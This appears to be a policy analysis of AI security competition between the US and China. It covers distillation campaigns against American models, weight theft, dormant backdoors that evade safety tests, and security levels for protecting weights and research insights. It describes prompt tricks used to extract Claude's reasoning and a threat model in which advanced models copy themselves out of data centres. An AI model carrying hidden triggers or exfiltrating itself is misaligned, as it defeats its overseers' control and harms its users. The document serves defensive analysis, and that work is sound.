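American officials worry about faults in Chinese models, and Lohn suggests that Beijing fears hidden triggers in American ones. He reasons that Beijing's political demands on its own developers show it knows a developer can shape a model's behaviour, and that Chinese officials have probably read about the 250 documents. This is an American analyst's inference, but Chinese authorities have voiced a related fear about hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. Some American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location, which is different from letting someone disable them but is unlikely to reassure a suspicious buyer.

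A leak of Anthropic's code in the spring of 2026 gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. Lohn reports that the code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy Anthropic's product. Mahmood mentions only speculation that Anthropic's coding tool inserts false data into its answers when it detects possible distillation. Such a feature would target copiers, but Chinese officials might wonder what else an American company would put into its models' answers.

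A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off any customer at any time, without needing a hidden trigger in the model. American AI companies already refuse to serve China. A state can avoid this risk by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, but it then has to trust that nobody has planted a fault in it. A country without its own frontier model has to accept one of these risks or use a weaker model.

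### A fault that waits

A stolen model or method may eventually show up in a rival's products. Mahmood notes that DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT, which he takes as a sign of how much of their training data came from OpenAI. This gave investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove distillation, because the web is full of ChatGPT's answers.

A dormant backdoor leaves no such trace. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take four and a half years. A bias like R1's is easier to find, because testers can guess which groups a Chinese model might treat badly and compare thousands of answers. Fedasiuk warns that a model with a backdoor can pass the leading safety tests, so good results can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

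The SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for about nine months, even though the intruders were using their access to spy. A saboteur preparing for war has good reason to wait before using a planted fault, because using it once may reveal it. When the fault appeared, the victim would have to decide during a crisis whether an enemy or an ordinary mistake had caused it, and whether to switch off every other system that used the same model.

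Waiting is also risky for the saboteur, who can't easily check that the fault still works. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the next model may not have the fault. But any flawed code the old model wrote could stay in use for years.

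## What have outsiders taken from AI companies so far?

Outsiders have obtained internal messages, chip designs and training data from AI companies and their suppliers. Nobody has publicly confirmed any theft of a frontier model's weights. In the biggest accusations of 2026, American companies and then the US government said that Chinese developers had distilled American models.

### Messages, chip designs and training data

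In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and, as Toner told the Senate, took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker had read an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told their staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

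The newspaper relied on unnamed people who knew about the intrusion. Their accounts make it fairly clear what kind of information the hacker saw, but not which methods it included or whether a competitor ever learned of them.

The evidence is much stronger against Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google as a software engineer. In 2022 and 2023 he copied large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the AI chips Google designs and some about the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Toner says he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

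Ding's job gave him access to the secrets, so he did not have to break in. To convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that China gained anything. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the original indictment accused him of sharing the secrets with two Chinese companies. The supercomputer software might have been more useful to them than the chip designs, because any developer with many chips has to solve the problems that the software addresses.

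In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes from the data supplier Mercor. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. She does not identify the hackers, and it is unclear whether any AI developer has used the data. A thief who wants examples written by experts may find it easier to break into one such supplier than into each of its customers.

That April, the trade magazine Security Management reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, which it was then offering only to selected organisations. The investigation does not mean the claims are true. Even if they were, someone who gets into another person's account can use a model only until the company closes the account, and never obtains the model's weights. The leak of Anthropic's code that spring, mentioned in the previous section, revealed some of the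 company's software but not its models' weights.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Toner's list of the AI secrets that thieves had already taken included no weights either. The main American complaints of 2026, including the White House memo of April and the security agencies' advisory of September, are about distillation. In another, a February letter to the House Select Committee on the CCP, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers from its models.

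Model weights have leaked from at least two AI companies. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither model was among the best of its time. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, but American companies avoid doing this with their best models by selling access instead.

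### What silence can show

Those two leaks became public because the leakers published the files. A spy would keep stolen files secret, so the lack of a confirmed case of spying is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some state has copied a frontier model's weights. How much the silence should lower that estimate depends on how likely the public would be to hear of such a theft:

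- If the public would hear of 80 per cent of such thefts, the estimate should fall to about 5 per cent.
- If it would hear of 25 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 16 per cent.
- If it would never hear of them, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

The lower figures for exposure seem more realistic for a capable intelligence service. The AI company may not notice the copying, and if it does, it may not disclose it for fear of worrying customers and investors. OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year before the public did. An intelligence agency that discovered a theft might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knew.

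The lack of reported thefts is better evidence that other thieves haven't taken a model, because what they did with it would be hard to miss. An employee who believed everyone should have the model would publish it, and a criminal gang would probably demand a ransom or try to sell it.

When Anthropic released a new Claude model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax probably did not already have a copy of that model, because with a stolen copy it could have generated as many answers as its chips allowed without opening false accounts. However, a company short of chips might still prefer to use Anthropic's computers. The switch also does not rule out theft by Chinese intelligence, which might not share a stolen model with private companies.

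### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced the best-known form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. With today's language models, it usually goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty software, and writes thousands of problems that require it.
2. It sends the problems to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as it can get.
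3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce answers like the ones that remain.
5. It tests the student and sends the teacher more problems of the kind that the student still gets wrong.

In the fourth step, the student processes the teacher's answer one token at a time and estimates the probability of each token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. The penalty for each token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave it, so the penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and only 0.1 for 90 per cent. After enough examples, the student starts to answer new problems the way the teacher does.

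In the original method, the student was also trained on the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer. Rating a picture as 90 per cent likely to be a dog and 9 per cent likely to be a wolf gives more information than just answering "dog". An AI company's customers usually see only the chosen words, so they get less information from each answer and need more answers to train a student.

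A developer can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts at problems, then train the student to produce more of what earned high grades. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that this kind of grading is most useful when success is hard to judge. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to decide whether a student has properly converted a large piece of software into another programming language.

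Many American companies hide their models' reasoning, partly because it is good training material. Distillers try to get around this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced them.

Distillation is often legitimate. Google uses it to make its cheaper Flash models from larger Gemini models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers make specialised versions of its models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

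### Why it cannot copy a whole model

A developer cannot work out the teacher model's weights from its answers, because two models with completely different weights can give the same answers. The developer needs a student model that is already good enough to learn from those answers, and building one takes its own design, its own chips and trillions of words of other training data. Toner concludes that distillation can only be one part of a larger training process.

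The student model also learns mainly about what its developer thought to ask. A hundred thousand answers about software may make it much better at programming without teaching it any chemistry. Someone who steals the weights gets both skills, along with any others they did not know to ask about.

Safeguards may not carry over either. If a distiller asks only harmless questions about programming, the answers it saves will include few refusals of dangerous requests. Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's protections, and that the danger grows if the developer publishes the weights. But a developer can train its own model to refuse such requests, however it got the rest of its data, so weak safeguards in a Chinese model are partly its developer's choice.

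### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
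| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of software tools | Technical traces, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' distillation questions with questions from ordinary customers. No single question looked suspicious, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar questions about the same narrow skills.

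This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and outsiders cannot check its records. The company also used the report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold those competitors back. But the account is detailed, and other companies have described similar activity. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning, though it did not name who was behind it. Anthropic says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own services. These reports are unlikely to all be misreadings of ordinary use.

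Anthropic knows much less about what the developers did with the answers. It could see the questions arrive, but not the training that followed.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens when it trained R1 to imitate good answers. CNAS says that even if the three companies had split the total, each share would be larger than that "by orders of magnitude".

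The companies' shares of the exchanges were far from equal. DeepSeek had only about 1 per cent. At the average exchange length implied by Lambert's estimate, that comes to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set. MiniMax, with about 80 per cent, would have collected well over 100 billion tokens.

Anthropic's figures suggest a large operation at MiniMax and a small one at DeepSeek, the company whose success most alarmed Washington. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article on the law and national security website Just Security, reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

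### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the accusation official in a memo. In the memo, quoted in the Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms*, he wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with tricks to make models reveal proprietary information.

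He did not publish that information. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he named no specific Chinese models and accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. His figure for the number of accounts is similar to the one Anthropic published two months earlier. The memo may therefore partly repeat the companies' evidence, and if so, it adds less than a separate government investigation would.

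Kratsios wrote that models copied through distillation did not match the full performance of the originals, though they cost less and could look competitive on selected tests. He also argued that companies that depend on distillation may not be able to sustain their models' abilities as American defences improve.

The quoted parts of the memo describe people using false accounts to query commercially available models, but some readers understood it differently. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreigners were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. Someone who reads only the newspaper's account could easily conclude that China had stolen the weights.

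### The September advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. companies' models. The agencies say these six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

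The advisory makes new allegations that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year to improve its models' reasoning.

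The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They base it on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but even a huge campaign might supply only a small part of what a developer needs. Readers cannot judge how much distillation contributed because the advisory does not show how much other data the companies used, how much of their own research went into the models, or how much worse the models would have been without answers from American models. The agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish.

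Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the 12 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 models existed. It later updated V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant those versions, but most of the 12 models came out too late to explain the original R1's success.

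Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so using it is no evidence of wrongdoing.

The case of Kimi K3 fits better, but it also shows the limits of distillation. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine K3 in the final weeks before its release, but K3 must have had most of its general knowledge by then. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in June.

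### Beijing's reply

The next day, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a common and neutral method that lets models learn from one another. The ministry accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models. It also objected to security agencies defending the interests of private companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

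The ministry is right that the practice is common, including when a company copies another company's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites a statement by OpenAI that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted using output from its models to train those of his own company, xAI. An admission in court is good evidence, even though OpenAI had an interest in publicising it.

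The comparison with Chinese models is weaker. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, so American companies that train on R1's answers have permission. The Chinese companies that used Claude had no such permission, and they apparently went to a lot of trouble to hide who they were. The ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts, though it complained that some American companies' terms include unfair geographical restrictions.

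American companies face a charge of double standards that is harder to answer. Artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training models on copyrighted work without permission. An AI company that considers it fair to learn from other people's books without asking is in an awkward position when it complains that someone has learned from its model. It can reply that its customers agreed to a contract and the distillers lied to get one, but many authors never had the chance to set any terms.

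### Is distillation illegal?

Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. The competitor can sue for breach of contract, but the breach is not by itself a crime. Toner says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese campaigns had broken their terms. Suing a company in China would be difficult, particularly since the Chinese government has called some of those terms unfair.

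A claim of trade-secret theft would be more serious, but it might not succeed. American law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. A distiller could argue that it bought a service and studied the results, while the AI company could argue that the distiller used a false identity to buy something it was not entitled to.

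The court would also have to decide what the secret was. An answer that the company would sell to any customer is hardly secret, but Toner suggests that if enough answers allow a competitor to recreate the company's training data, that data might count as the stolen secret. According to Just Security, whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets at all is a novel question, and prosecutors might do better with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, because the distillers used fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. An indictment would also be hard to enforce against people in China, according to the same article.

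In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. Existing laws may not clearly cover the practice, since there would be less need for a new one if they did.

### How much has distillation helped?

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers matters to the case for security, because protecting a model's weights does not stop customers from querying the model and training their own on its answers. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close behind, an American company could keep out every spy and still lose most of its lead.

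The agencies think extraction is the core of Chinese AI development. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. Toner doubts that extraction is the main cause and thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including other ways of obtaining American technology.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 contains the best public demonstration of how powerful distillation can be. The company trained two versions of an Alibaba model with 32 billion learned numbers. One version practised on problems and learned from its own successes, and scored 47 per cent on a difficult school mathematics competition. The other learned from answers written by R1 and scored 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train the second version, far fewer than the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes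 to Moonshot.

But this was an easy case for distillation. R1 was about 20 times larger than the student and much more capable, so the student had a lot of room to improve. DeepSeek could also see all of R1's reasoning. A Chinese company distilling Claude is training a model that is only some months behind Claude, and it may have to guess at Claude's reasoning.

CNAS argues that these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worth the money. This is persuasive evidence that distillation helps, but a company will also pay for a small advantage. CNAS also points to China's underdeveloped market for specialised training data, which would make answers from American models more valuable. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, though he did not say how much difference the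 shortcuts make.

Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that distillation could produce this pattern, since technical skills may be easier to copy. But the pattern would also appear if Chinese companies had concentrated on the skills customers pay for, so test results can't show whether distillation caused it.

A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. It would also require the developer's data and unfinished model, which no outsider has. Smaller experiments would be affordable, but their results might not hold for the largest models.

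MiniMax's campaign allows an easier test of how much distillation helps. Anthropic caught it before MiniMax released the model it was training, and knew which skills the company was after. Researchers could compare how much the finished model improved at those skills with how much it improved at others. If, for example, it gained 12 points in the targeted skills and 5 in the rest, distillation might account for some or all of the 7-point difference. Seven points would be an overestimate if MiniMax had also put more of its own effort into the targeted skills, and an underestimate if the copied answers had improved the other skills as well.

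If American companies managed to block distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind, that would suggest the answers taken from American models had mattered a great deal. But Chinese companies are also finding it harder to rent chips abroad, so it would be unclear which obstacle had widened the gap.

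## Can AI companies keep out a determined state, and at what cost?

An AI company can limit distillation by checking its customers more carefully. It has to secure its buildings, computers, suppliers and staff to keep spies away from its weights and methods. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) concluded that no company could yet do this well enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. AI companies would have to work very differently to come close.

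### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These "attack vectors" range from tricking an employee out of a password to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class.

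In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this scheme to algorithmic insights. The table's last column gives examples of what they added. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | To protect weights | To protect insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as a second login step | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
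| SL2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence | Formal barriers between projects; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
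| SL4 | A standard state operation: 100 people, a year and $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers | Separate encryption for each project; travel limits; searches at the exit |
| SL5 | A state's top priority: 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection; top-secret standards; eight layers | All work at secure sites; government-style vetting; possibly housing on site |

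To decide which defences belonged at each level, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company. If only states scored above 1 for an attack, the defence against it went into SL4 or SL5. Eight attacks met this condition, and a company that has worried only about criminals may not have prepared for any of them.

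The scores are expert judgements. Most experts rated fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. Neither study tested the levels by attacking companies that had reached them.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Security specialists with government experience said most such operations never become public, so outsiders have few cases to learn from. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

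A good defence can also fail if a state keeps attacking. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a company had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, a state that tried ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure might be lower, because a failed attempt can alert the company.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

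A spy can't memorise several terabytes of weights but can easily remember a new training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore found more ways to steal insights than weights. They listed 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier study. The six new ones include getting information from former employees, drawing current ones into talking about their work, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

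Twenty experts gave their views, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half in writing. They worried most about human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or manipulating people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit a badly configured system, an exposed password or a talkative former employee, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes.

A company can lock its weights in a few servers and let employees use the model without copying it, but it can't lock away insights that researchers need to understand to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. For example, the team that designs a new model might not learn how another team prepares its training data, so a spy in either team would learn only part of how the model is made.

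Compartmentalization also makes research harder, since good ideas often come from combining the work of several teams. At SL5, people in one of the most sensitive compartments would work in no other compartment.

Aschenbrenner is more optimistic in Situational Awareness. He thinks that only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, and that a company could vet and monitor them. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. Their example is a good reason to think AI companies could hide more from competitors than they do now, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep secrets from intelligence services, which can threaten an employee's family or spend years placing a spy.

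### What the top level would take

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the group's first draft of the requirements.

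Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the weights in even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only approved code could run. A physical limit on how quickly data could leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other defence failed.

The limit works because a model is a very large file and its answers are small. An enclave that can send out one megabyte a second could send about 250,000 tokens of answers every second, but a thief using the whole connection would need 32 days to copy a 2.8-terabyte model, the approximate size of Kimi K3.

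Limiting how much data can leave works much less well for a popular product. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of text, which is more data than the whole model. A limit high enough for its customers would also let a thief copy the weights in less than a day, unless the company detected them hidden among the answers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. The difference between systems may explain part of this disagreement, since each side could be right about a different kind.

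The draft also requires better chips. With confidential computing, a model stays encrypted except inside the processor that is running it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer can't read it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some protection, and that commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them long before they need them.

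Vetting staff may be even harder. The draft proposes five levels of background checks and a rule that at least two people be present in the most secure areas. It leaves open whether a private company can investigate its employees thoroughly enough. Gekker and colleagues explain that government clearance investigations examine applicants' finances, foreign contacts and travel, and that applicants can face legal penalties for lying. Governments also have secure sites, hackers who can test a company's defences with methods that private testers lack, and intelligence about foreign spies.

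Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need help from national security agencies. If work started in early 2026, companies would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, well after the Task Force's target. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the paper's advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper. Their SL5 estimate is still plausible, because a company would have to build new facilities, get better chips and set up a vetting system.

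Government help might not be enough either. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even after a crash effort by private companies, if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. But spies and hackers have taken secrets from American intelligence agencies, and Aschenbrenner mentions the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

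### How secure are the companies now?

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Her estimate is one expert's opinion and is more than a year old. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2, no matter how good the rest of its security was.

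More recent evidence also points to SL3 or below. In early 2026, Gekker and colleagues still treated reaching SL3 as about a year's work. Outside assessments that the Financial Times reported later that year put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or below. Anthropic accepts that a highly capable state might get round Mythos 5's safeguards. This admission is more credible than a claim to be secure would be, because AI companies have good reason to play down such weaknesses.

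Companies' safety frameworks show what they think they will need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, that recommends the following levels:

- Level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks.
- Level 3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research.
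- Level 4 for a model that can automate AI research.

If these numbers match RAND's, the framework allows a lot of risk. Level 2 isn't designed to stop a well-funded terrorist group, one of the attackers people worry about most when it comes to weapons. Level 4 isn't designed to stop a state's top-priority operation, yet Thiergart and colleagues consider protecting a company close to fully automated AI research a primary reason to build SL5.

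On this evidence, the leading companies can probably keep out most opportunistic hackers, but they could not count on stopping even a standard operation by a leading state. Such states may not have got in yet, since each can run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time and may have preferred other targets. Aschenbrenner similarly says that companies don't need perfect security at once, but need to improve their security faster than China's interest in them grows.

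A single security level can also misrepresent how secure a company is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. A state that couldn't copy the model could then try to recruit the people who knew how to build the next one.

### Will AI help the attacker or the defender first?

An AI company can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws months before outsiders can use the model. It can repair its own software at once but must wait for suppliers to fix theirs. Thiergart noted in 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models could find their way through AISI's hardest test network unaided.

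A company's head start against a foreign attacker depends on the AI lead it is trying to protect. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber skills, the company has about that long before anyone can use a model as capable as its own without restrictions. It has less time if the attackers have a better unreleased model or can bypass the safeguards on the company's own model.

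AI could help defenders most against the best-equipped states, which keep collections of software flaws that defenders don't know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study that found an average of 6.9 years passed between a hacker finding such a flaw and someone else disclosing it. If AI models find the same flaws within months, an intelligence service could lose much of its collection. It could use AI to find new flaws, but would have less time to use them before someone fixed them.

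Attackers still need only one way in, and AI lets them try more routes with little effort. Suppose an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each of four independent layers of security, and so a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through all four. If AI raises the chance for each layer to 30 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 1 in 120. The defence is then 81 times as likely to fail, even though each layer still stops most intruders. Defenders benefit in the same way if AI makes each layer stronger.

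Finding software flaws does not stop an employee who has taken a bribe. AI also creates new problems inside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to many projects could reveal one team's secrets to another, undoing the barriers between them. AI-written software may also contain new flaws. Thiergart thinks companies should treat advanced models as a new kind of insider threat, since a model might try to take control of the data centre or copy itself out of it.

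AI that finds security flaws probably helps an AI company before it helps attackers, provided the company uses it on its own systems before releasing it and fixes what it finds. The advantage would shrink once attackers had a similar model. This is an inference from tests of the models, not from attacks on AI companies, and it applies to only one of the ways a state could get in.

### What tight security costs

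The first two levels would place little burden on most companies. SL3 would noticeably restrict how people work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect SL4 and SL5 to reshape the whole organisation.

At SL4, researchers with access to the most sensitive insights might need permission to travel abroad and have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They could work remotely only from approved locations, and someone would check their papers and social media posts for secrets. At SL5, they could no longer work on these insights from home and might have to live at or near their work site.

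Good AI researchers can usually choose between several employers, so a company with strict security rules may find it harder to recruit them. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants new security systems that adopt only some government practices.

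Foreign-born researchers would bear much of the burden. At SL5, access to some insights might be restricted to people cleared by one country's government. Thiergart thinks that foreign citizens hold a very high proportion of technical jobs at American AI companies and that the companies can't replace some of them. She has no reliable figures, though. One of her examples is a guess about how many of a company's technical staff are East Asian, which doesn't show how many are American citizens.

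Linwei Ding's conviction shows that the danger from employees is real, but one case is very weak evidence about a company's other Chinese staff. Treating them all as suspects could also backfire by driving some of them back to China, which would give Chinese companies the practical experience that is hardest to steal.

Strict security could also reduce sales. RAND would not require complete isolation for models in commercial use, but says more research is needed on keeping them available at SL5. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a company at that level could run its models for customers at all. Thiergart and colleagues expect lost sales to matter less as companies get more of their models' value from using them for their own research. Until then, a company that stopped selling its best model would lose income it needs to buy chips.

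Nobody has measured how much these security measures would slow research. The usual figure of 10 per cent comes from Aschenbrenner, who used it as an illustration. The 20 experts who assessed the protection of insights are also a poor guide to the slowdown, since only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The experts who stressed the need for strict measures generally accepted that these would be expensive, but disagreed with the others about whether the protection was worth it.

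### When is the slowdown worth it?

Suppose the United States has a six-month lead, with a 50 per cent chance that a theft cuts it to one month. The expected lead, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 3.5 months.

Now suppose better security slows American research by 10 per cent for a year. That costs 1.2 months, so the lead without a theft is 4.8 months. If *p* is the remaining chance of a theft, the expected lead is:

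4.8 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4.8 − 3.8*p*

The expected lead is at least 3.5 months only if *p* is about 34 per cent or less. Security that cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 40 per cent would therefore leave the country worse off, but cutting it to 20 per cent would raise the expected lead to about 4 months.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

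| Assumption | Security pays if the remaining chance of theft is at most |
|---|---|
| As above | 34% |
| Security slows research by 5% | 43% |
| Security slows research by 20% | 4% |
| The lead is 12 months | 44% |
| The chance of theft without better security is 80% | 74% |
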